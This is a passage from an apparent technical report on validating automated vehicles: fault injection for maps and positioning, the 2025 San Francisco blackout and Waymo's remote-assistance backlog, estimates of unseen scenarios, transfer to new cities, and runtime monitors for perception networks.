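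Engineers have to weight the failure rate from this test by the frequency from the second step, as with any test that seeks out rare conditions. An average is therefore misleading if large power cuts are not visible in it.

Wood and colleagues list capabilities that testers can turn into pass criteria for the fourth step. An automated car should determine when it no longer achieves its specified performance, switch to degraded performance, and detect when degraded performance is unavailable. This last capability is easy to overlook. A car that falls back on lane markings when it loses its satellite position has no fallback on a street where the markings have worn away, so testers need to inject both faults together.

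### Wrong maps and lost positions

Wood and colleagues class the map as an "a-priori" sensor, meaning one whose measurements were taken before the drive. Their verification plan covers it separately, alongside localization, which includes satellite positioning.

A car can check its map by comparing it with the camera image. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, which leaves 80 centimetres on each side when the car is centred. If the car reports a mismatch only when map and camera differ by more than 50 centimetres, an error just below this limit goes unnoticed and can reduce the margin on one side to about 30 centimetres. Testers can find the actual limit by shifting the lane in the map file in steps of 10 centimetres. The road stays unchanged, so they can test hundreds of mismatches on one stretch of proving ground.

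This comparison fails if workers have moved the lane but left the old line visible. The camera may then track the old line, which agrees with the old map, so the car detects no mismatch. Testers therefore also need a road with misleading lane markings. Roadworks are a demanding case because they can make signs, markings and maps wrong at once. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways. The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

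Losing the satellite position limits how long a car can keep driving. Suppose the car drives at 50 km/h and estimates its position from its wheels and motion sensors, with a sideways error that grows by 20 centimetres every 100 metres. If it can tolerate an error of 50 centimetres, it can travel 250 metres, which takes 18 seconds. Gentle braking takes 48 metres, so the car has to start braking after about 200 metres unless markings or landmarks have corrected its estimate. A test can directly check whether the car brakes in time. It should also cover different places, because stopping in a tunnel may be more dangerous than driving on slowly.

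A false position is harder to handle than a missing one. If the reported position drifts sideways by 5 centimetres per second, a check for sudden jumps never triggers, and after ten seconds the car may be half a metre off course. Testers can inject jumps and slow drifts by altering the coordinates before they reach the car's software.

### Worn markings and damaged signs

Lane lines support lane keeping, constrain the planned path and help to align the car with its map, according to the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Worn paint can therefore impair all three at once. The survey lists worn markings, shadows and changes in lighting among the conditions that strongly affect how lines appear to a detector.

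Establishing how much wear a given detector tolerates is harder. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) reports that learned detectors are much more robust than older image-processing methods, which were sensitive to worn lines. But these detectors locate lanes without measuring how visible or continuous the paint is, and the paper finds no unified, scalable method for measuring it. A high average score on a public dataset therefore doesn't show how worn the lines can be before the car should stop relying on them.

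A team can set such a limit itself by grading recorded stretches of road by how much paint remains and reporting the position error for each grade. It should score stretches with moved lanes separately. Lane detectors are meant to recover lines that are "visible or inferable", so they may continue a line across a gap in the paint. That helps on a worn road, but where the lane has shifted, the inferred line may lead the car the wrong way.

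Formal verification results for traffic sign networks are only weak evidence of how the networks handle damaged signs, because rust, graffiti and bent posts do not resemble the small pixel changes that verifiers examine. Testers therefore have to photograph damaged signs or reproduce the damage.

### The San Francisco power failure

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, describe what happened to Waymo's driverless taxis. One is from Waymo (2026). The other is the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of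 the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems for hours |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests to Waymo's remote staff begin to far exceed the usual number |
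| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that it can cross, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large outage, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

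Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of these were at dark signals. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the others, in at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (Its summary also speaks of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars.)

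The city identified 42 incidents with automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, with one transit vehicle delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four and believes that its records miss many cases. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

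Critics blamed Waymo's operations more than the cars' driving. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that it showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number three weeks later.

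Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its managers apologised and called the delay in communicating with the city unacceptable, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But the company told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. That claim is hard to reconcile with the delayed ambulance. Waymo's managers also cited an 88% reduction in crashes with serious injuries, but crash figures do not include harm to a patient who waits 40 minutes longer for help.

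### Why the requests piled up

A system that works on normal days can fail within minutes in a blackout. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, 2 arrive each minute and nobody waits. In a blackout, 60 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take five minutes to reach the front.

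The queue grows more slowly over time because a waiting car sends no further requests. If the fleet has 800 cars, the queue levels off when about 267, a third of the fleet, are stopped. The other two thirds then send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer, and each stopped car waits nearly seven minutes. Every answered car drives on to the next dark signal and may soon send another request. This fits what happened in San Francisco, where the streets stayed blocked even though nearly all the stops ended without a retrieval.

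Doubling the fleet to 1,600 cars with the same staff would leave 1,067 of them stationary, four times as many as before. This supports the city's request for emergency requirements that grow with fleet size. Reducing the number of requests is also effective. If the cars send requests half as often, 30 arrive each minute, and the original staff can cope.

With fewer confirmations, the car also makes more crossings on its own judgement, and these need their own evidence. Even if all 7,000 crossings had been independent and free of hazards, they would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 2,300 on the hazard rate, with 95% confidence. They were not independent because they took place on one day in one city, and a person had confirmed the decision in some of them.

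### Testing the fleet as one system

Passing a test at each intersection does not validate the response to a failure that affects the whole fleet. A team could test 3,000 dark signals one at a time, with a remote employee answering promptly each time, and never see requests queue. Assuming that requests arrive independently is the same error as assuming that camera and lidar fail independently. If requests did arrive independently at an average of 2 a minute, the chance of more than 40 in a given minute would be below 1 in 10³⁸, but a single power cut makes such an overload likely because it affects many cars at once.

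Power is only one of the things a fleet shares. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, and the police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some passengers were stranded for hours (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). In San Francisco, heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*). In November, several Waymo cars got stuck at flooded streets and the company paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A setting for blackouts helps with none of these, so engineers have to ask what happens when each shared element, from the software version to the depot's power supply, fails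 for all cars at once.

A fleet test needs its own goal, for example that no car blocks a lane for more than two minutes when the full fleet is in service and a third of the traffic signals are dark. Simulation can estimate how many requests the cars would send to staff. The team needs a drill with the real staff to measure how quickly they answer, because people may take longer per request when the situation is confusing. Waiting for real blackouts would take too long, because the team would need 59 blackouts without serious disruption to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of blackouts cause serious disruption.

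San Francisco wants operators to write emergency plans and test them with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. Smart Cities Dive quotes a similar proposal to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. California's new rules partly address this need. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of a closed emergency area within two minutes. The department can also limit fleet size. Manufacturers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before deployment, but a fleet could drive that distance without encountering a large power cut.

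GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) gives the text of a state law, signed on 30 September 2026, that addresses the queue itself. From July 2028, manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and enough staff to respond to requests immediately. But the manufacturer's own hazard analysis determines that maximum, and an analysis that treats requests as independent would set it far too low for a blackout. The staffing duty also lapses when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the cars' connection, and a long power cut could cause such a failure. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision issued in September, covers five topics, including airports and permit reinstatement, but not emergency planning.

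Outsiders cannot yet check whether Waymo's changes would be enough. The company has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but at the March hearing it declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city would also need the request rate and how long staff take to answer each request to repeat the queue calculation with real numbers.

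## How is behaviour in novel environments validated?

A car that enters a new city, climate or country will meet some situations that nobody has thought of. Engineers can't list these and test each one in advance, as they can with failures of the external aids that the car relies on. Before the move, the car's developers have to decide which of their test results still apply there and estimate how much they have not yet seen.

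### Which evidence carries over?

An environment can be new because it combines familiar things differently, contains an unknown kind of object or rule, or differs in how often familiar things occur. A move to another city usually involves all three.

| What is new | Example | Evidence that carries over | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combination | A road worker holds a pole with a stop sign on it | How well the car detects signs and people separately | What the car does when they occur together |
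| The kind of object or rule | A kangaroo; traffic that keeps to the left | Braking, and detection of unidentified obstacles | Recognition and the correct response |
| The frequencies | Three times as much low sun | Failure rate per encounter in each condition | How often each condition occurs |

If a new environment changes only how often triggering events occur, most of the evidence still holds. The team has to measure the event rates again but can keep the probability of failure at each event, which Betschinske and colleagues treat as a separate factor. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) points out that measuring the rates can be difficult, because they may differ between countries and the data may not be public.

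*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) tries such a correction on real road tests. From week to week, the cars made more U-turns, large vehicles cut in more often, and temporary road changes forced the cars to slow down. Reweighting the results of one period to match the mix of situations in two later periods left relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50%. But these were small changes within one test programme. Reweighting can't help with a condition missing from the old data, and the failure probability in a given condition may also change if, for example, low sun in the new city usually shines on wet streets. A team should check a sample of encounters in each important condition before relying on the old rates.

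New combinations are harder to validate. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In the first scene the car should wait for the pedestrian and then go, but in the second it has to stay until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car can respond wrongly even if its detector recognises every sign and every person. Engineers can stage such a scene on a proving ground once somebody has thought of it. Until then, they have to assume that its parts don't interact, which is the same assumption they make about combinations that pairwise testing leaves out.

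Very little evidence carries over to a new kind of object. A car whose training data contained no kangaroos can at best treat one as an unidentified obstacle, so the useful results are those showing that its lidar detects objects of that size and that it brakes for them. An unfamiliar traffic rule can be worse. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images may react to a kangaroo, but it can miss a new rule because the road may look ordinary. For example, drivers in Germany have to use the right-hand lane of a motorway when possible, while drivers in the US do not.

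### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next event will be of a new kind:

probability of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of all events.

Suppose engineers sort 5,000 events recorded by test cars into kinds, and 30 of these kinds occur only once. The estimated probability that the next event will be of a new kind is then 30/5,000, or 0.6%. This works because an event picked at random from the record can stand in for the next event, and its kind is absent from the other 4,999 only if it occurred once, which is true of 30 events in 5,000. Chance can easily move the estimate by 0.2 percentage points. The estimate also includes harmless new events, so it is not a rate of hazardous behaviour.

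The estimate depends heavily on how finely the engineers sort events. If they count every pedestrian as the same kind of event, few kinds will occur only once. If they also record clothing, posture and background, almost every event is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With an even finer division, about 95% of the probability fell on kinds with fewer than five examples. Even this figure leaves out kinds that never occurred, because the calculation uses observed frequencies. A team could get almost any result by choosing its categories after counting, so it should fix them beforehand and separate two events only if they differ in how hard they are to detect or in what the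 car should do.

The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same mix as the recorded ones, so it fails when the cars move to a place with a different mix. Suppose the 5,000 events come from a desert city and the cars then go to a northern one, where 4% of events involve snowbanks, trams and other things the desert city lacks (invented figures). The estimate is still 0.6%, although at least 4% of events will be new. More driving in the desert would lower the estimate further, but at least 4% of events in the northern city would still be new.

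The team has to count again in the new city. If 20 of the first 500 events there are of kinds missing from the old list, the share is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 6%. The team then adds these kinds to the list. To estimate the probability that the next event is of a kind still missing, it counts the kinds that occurred exactly once in the new city and never in the old one. If there are five, the estimate has fallen to 5/500, or 1%.

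### When can a team stop collecting?

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) propose a stopping rule based on the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many football pictures a collector must buy to own every player.

1. Engineers sort recorded driving into scenario types, such as "lane change" or "cut-in", and calculate the share of each.
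2. They add a hypothetical type that nobody has seen, with a small share p, and scale the other shares down to make room.
3. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has occurred, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times.
4. The number of draws that is enough in, say, 99% of the repetitions is the amount of data required. If the team has recorded more than that without finding a new type, it can stop.

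One of their examples has 45 types of highway scenario and 50,000 recorded scenarios. If a hypothetical further type has a share of 1 in 10,000, the rule requires 46,561 scenarios at 99%, so collection can stop. If its share is 1 in 100,000, the rule requires 512,982, so collection has to continue. The first figure is close to the 46,052 given by −ln(0.01)/p, the formula for a test without hazardous events, because the hypothetical type is so much rarer than the others that waiting for it takes up nearly all the collection time.

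The rule considers only one missing type. If 100 unknown types each made up 0.01% of traffic, or 1% together, a collection of 46,561 scenarios would have about a 60% chance of missing at least one of them. The rule also requires independent samples from the right place. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains.

They also found that the number of known types hardly affected the result, but most of the distributions they used were invented. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to scenarios recorded on German motorways, which a neural network had sorted into 64, 128 or 253 categories. For a hypothetical category with a share of 1 in 1,000, the rule required 3,853, 29,986 and 35,773 scenarios respectively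 at 95%. Finer sorting creates known categories that are very rare, and the simulated collection has to continue until those appear too. The network had learned the categories from 9,841 scenarios, so the same data would count as complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. The team had also balanced the data between keeping the lane, changing left and changing right, so about two thirds of the scenarios are lane changes and the shares do not describe ordinary traffic.

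Neither method has become an accepted standard. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding scenarios from the road but lack a reliable way to tell when they have enough.

### Why fixing each surprise may barely help

Even a team that fixes every surprise it meets may make little progress. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Over a billion miles of testing, each car meets about 1,000 surprises. The last row of the table adds the Good-Turing estimate to his figures.

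| | Car with few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Distance between two surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds that occur during the test | Practically all | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after every fix | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Probability that the next surprise is of a new kind | Almost 0 | 99% |

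For the car with many kinds of surprise, the billion miles reveal about 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds. Fixing them all removes 1% of the surprises, so the average distance between surprises grows by only 1%. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because events that are each very rare make up a large part of the total probability. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make such a car acceptably safe, and that a car also has to notice when it is facing a surprise.

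The example shows what could happen, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A team can check its record of surprises to see whether they follow such a distribution. If almost every surprise is the first of its kind, as in the right-hand column, further fixes will achieve little. The calculation also assumes that each fix repairs only one kind of surprise, which is plausible for hand-written rules. But retraining a detector with pictures of one unusual costume may also help it with other costumes, in which case surprises would disappear faster than in the example.

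Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* argues mathematically that learning itself slows down. In its constructed cases, the error for a moderately heavy tail is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For a heavier tail, the fourth root becomes the tenth root, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much. These limits apply only to the constructed cases and come from a company that sells driving systems. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail of real traffic is for a current car.

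### How much performance drops

Researchers can test a model in conditions missing from its training data. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear-day images and tested them on a second collection with fog, rain, snow and night. Average precision in detecting people fell by 9% to 13% in fog, 21% to 27% in rain, 1% to 11% in snow and 35% to 49% at night.

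Most of the loss came from missed people. YOLO11m, one of the best detectors, found 55% of the people on clear days and 36% at night, while the share of its reports that were correct hardly changed, at 75% and 74%. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier studies, and adds that a confidence threshold chosen on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions. The detector's confidence values did not reveal the loss either. For YOLO11m and two related detectors, the average gap between confidence and actual correctness stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. That measure covers only the boxes a detector reports, so missed people do not affect it.

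The second collection also came from different roads and cameras, and the study included no clear-weather images from it, so weather alone may not explain the drops. The steepest drops, 73% to 91% for trucks at night, are based on only 22 trucks, compared with 829 people. A commercial detector would be trained on night images, so the results describe the effect of leaving a condition out of the training data.

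Several studies use nuScenes, which contains drives in Boston and Singapore, to measure the effect of a new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a driving model on Boston alone and tests it in three districts of Singapore. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained only on Singapore with models trained on both cities, testing all of them in Boston.

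| Test | Measure | Reference | Unfamiliar city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston model in Singapore; reference is the same model in Boston | Error of the planned path | 0.61 m | 1.06 to 1.32 m |
| | Planned paths with a collision | 0.01% | 0.10% to 0.51% |
| Singapore models in Boston; reference is models trained on both cities | Detection, mean average precision | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| | Overlap with the true road layout | 76.0 | 43.5 |
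| | Error of the planned path | 0.87 m | 1.05 m |
| | Planned paths with a collision | 0.37% | 0.44% |

The models trained on both cities had more than twice as much data, so the lower half of the table partly reflects a smaller training set. Results also vary between set-ups. *RoCA* (2025) reports an error of only 0.544 metres for the same type of model transferred from Boston to Singapore. The effect is consistently in the same direction, but its size in one study does not predict how much performance another car would lose.

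Developers can recover part of the loss without labelled data from the new city. Qian and colleagues generated training images in the style of Boston, which raised detection from 10.2 to 13.1 and cut collisions to 0.35%. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner from Boston further in a simulator built from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density. The planner then reached its goal in over 90% of nine-second simulated scenarios, up from 42%. It receives the positions of other vehicles directly, so the study did not test the detection of people on unfamiliar streets.

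An ordinary test set can hide poor performance in new places if it includes other drives through the training streets, because the model may benefit from having seen those places before. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares two versions of a model on the same 7,941 samples, which neither had used in training. Only one version could have seen those places in other drives. According to the paper, geographic overlap inflates driving scores. Splitting the data by drive is therefore not enough to support a claim about new places, and the team has to hold back whole districts or cities.

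### Entering a new area in stages

Wang and colleagues report that companies currently expand city by city, collecting human driving data in each new city and retraining on it. As a validation process, this has four steps.

1. Compare the new ODD with the old one. Engineers go through roads, signs, rules, road users, weather and local customs, and mark each entry as known, known with another frequency, or new.
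2. Collect data with human drivers. This gives the frequencies for reweighting, and shows how many events belong to kinds missing from the list. Some districts have to stay out of training so that they can serve as a test.
3. Test with staff on board, who can take over when the car meets something it can't handle.
4. Remove the staff and widen the service in stages, by number of cars, area, time of day and weather.

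Tesla's robotaxi service is a recent example of the last step. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, Tesla began commercial service in Austin in September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla told the agency it would gradually add vehicles and locations. The notice, which opens an inquiry into how Tesla certified the vehicles, includes no criteria for moving from one stage to the next.

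Suppose 20 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day in a new city for 30 days without a hazardous event. Over these 120,000 kilometres, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is one event per 40,000 kilometres. At that rate, a next stage covering twice the distance would average six hazardous events, and one covering ten times the distance would average 30. The first stages after a move should therefore grow slowly or keep staff on board, unless evidence from other cities has been shown to apply. The limit also holds only for the conditions of the completed stage. A month of driving in dry weather provides little evidence of how the cars will behave in snow, so the team should not add cars and new weather conditions at the same time.

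Two recalls of Waymo's robotaxis show that faults can remain hidden until the cars are in service. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, but Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the company updated the software and recalled 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026 the regulator opened an investigation into whether the remedy had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The count shows that the behaviour continued after the fix, but not that the rate stayed the same, because it covers a whole year of driving since then.

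The other recall, in June 2026, covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It was Waymo's second recall in two months. The remedy was a software fix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Five months later, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, possibly for a different reason.

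School buses and roadworks are common but difficult, because their meaning changes with a stop arm, a sign or a row of cones. These cases therefore resemble new combinations more than new objects. They suggest that a repair needs its own test goal. For school buses, the team could require 300 encounters in districts that supplied no training data. If the car stopped correctly every time, the test would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% per encounter.

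### Does broad training make new places ordinary?

Some developers expect that if a model trains on enough varied driving, little in the next city will be new to it. *GeoWAM* (2026) offers some of the best evidence for this. Its planner trained on NAVSIM's recordings and never on paths from nuScenes. With additional training on varied image sequences from a further dataset, it had an average error of 0.89 metres and a collision rate of 0.12% on nuScenes. Both figures were lower than those of any planner in the comparison that had trained on nuScenes. Without the additional training, its error and collision rate were 1.28 metres and 0.24%. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that variety of places matters more than the amount of data. Wang and colleagues cite work by the company Wayve in which a large model coped with unfamiliar cities that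 were similar enough to its training data, but still required local driving data for cities with distinctly different traffic.

The GeoWAM result is less general than it looks, because NAVSIM's recordings come from a collection that includes Boston and Singapore, cities that were not new to the planner even though the dataset was. The collision rate of 0.12% is about one planned path in 830, which is far too coarse to show anything about hazards that occur once in a million kilometres.

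Koopman, in his article on edge cases, expects broad training to leave a long tail of rare failures. He argues that the number of unusual situations is practically infinite, that expansion exposes more cars to them, and that retraining an end-to-end model may not remove a bad habit. He mentions a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for buses. He also regards the companies' use of remote staff as an admission that they cannot train for everything, and thinks a solution is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. The recalls support his point about retraining. The use of remote staff is weaker evidence because it shows that cars still meet situations they can't resolve, but not whether these are becoming rarer.

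Both sides can be right, because average performance may improve in every new city while the remaining failures become harder to find. Measurements of transfer between cities concern average performance, and so far they favour broad training. It is still unclear whether rare failures also decrease, but operators could find out from their own records. For each new city, they could publish the number of surprises per million kilometres in the first months and the share that were of a kind new to the whole fleet. If broad training prepares the fleet for new places, the rate of surprises should fall clearly from one city to the next. If the rate barely falls and most surprises are still of a new kind, the fleet resembles Koopman's example of a car facing 100,000 kinds of surprise.

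## What can monitoring during operation catch?

Some surprises will remain after testing, so a car also needs a way to detect them while it drives. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the learned function during operation and can trigger a response, such as slowing down. SMIRK's anomaly detector, which rejected the construction worker, is one example.

| What the monitor checks | Possible alarm | What it lets through |
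|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Thick fog, outside the ODD | Errors within the ODD |
| Similarity of the input to training data | An unusually dark image | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Internal activations | A box with unusual neuron activity behind it | Often a person without a box |
| Uncertainty | Several networks disagree | Errors that all the networks share |
| Plausibility of the output | A person vanishes in the middle of the road | A person the detector never reported |
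| The planned action, using a simple second detector | The lidar finds an obstacle and the car is not braking | Obstacles too low for the second detector |

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One rejects an image if the aircraft's position or angle is outside the approach path the system was designed for. Another computes four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects images whose values are extreme compared with the training data.

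One activation monitor records the activity in a late layer of the network for every correct detection in the training data. It groups similar records and puts the smallest possible box around each group, with one dimension per recorded value. During operation, it rejects any detection whose record falls outside all the boxes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which discards an output if the features that such an output normally relies on are absent from the network's internal state.

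Plausibility checks test the output against rules, for example that people do not vanish or grow to five metres tall. A newer variant for driving models that write out their reasoning compares this reasoning with the planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests such monitors and examines whether a mismatch predicts an unsafe path.

### Uncertainty estimates

An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks that process the same image, and disagreement between them counts as uncertainty. The ensemble doesn't help if all its networks learned from data without workwear and miss the same construction worker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem among 38 language models, where those that produced their outputs in similar ways tended to make the same mistakes.

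Conformal prediction uses a network's scores to make predictions with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a team wants its pedestrian detector to report at least 99% of people. The team takes 999 labelled people who were not in the training data and records the detector's highest confidence value for a box on each person. It sets the reporting threshold at the tenth-lowest of these values. If the next person comes from the same distribution, their value is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

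If ten or more of the 999 people have no box, no threshold can achieve the target. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a related problem in a study of railway signals. The study enlarged the detected boxes until they covered the signals, but two of the three detectors could not reach the target because some images had no box to enlarge. Many conformal methods calibrate only the position or class of objects the detector has found, so their guarantee doesn't cover people it missed.

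The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so the detector could still miss 12% of people in low sun. It holds only if conditions in use are similar to those during calibration. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), changes in weather, lighting or sensors may violate this assumption. In the case studies of *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), conformal monitors, including a version designed to tolerate some shift, missed their 90% target in nearly all cases. Methods that correct for shift exist, but they have to estimate how far the new data differ from the old. The guarantee is therefore weakest in new environments, where a monitor would be most useful.

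### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Many monitors look for unfamiliar input, known as out-of-distribution data, on the assumption that networks fail there. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. It also rejected correct answers, such as those one network still gave for 80% of images after their brightness was doubled.

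On the road, the share of missed errors could be far higher, because unfamiliar images are much rarer there than in these tests. As an invented example, suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and always causes an error, and the network also errs on one familiar image in 1,000. A perfect novelty detector would catch only about 9% of the errors.

Monitors should therefore be judged by the errors they catch. Dario and colleagues evaluated monitors this way on 2,212 runway images that were not used to train the network. The table shows their results converted into shares of the wrong outputs and of the correct outputs.

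| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors, since rejecting a fifth of the images at random would also catch about a fifth of the errors. Only the activation monitor clearly distinguished wrong outputs from correct ones. Together, the three monitors rejected 39% of the correct outputs but reduced the error rate among accepted images only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. However, the monitors were deliberately simple, and an aircraft outside its approved approach path should not use the network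 even when the output is correct.

The ranking changed on deliberately corrupted images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor for unfamiliar input rejected every image. The activation monitor rejected only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones, probably because the noise also disrupted the activations this monitor relies on.

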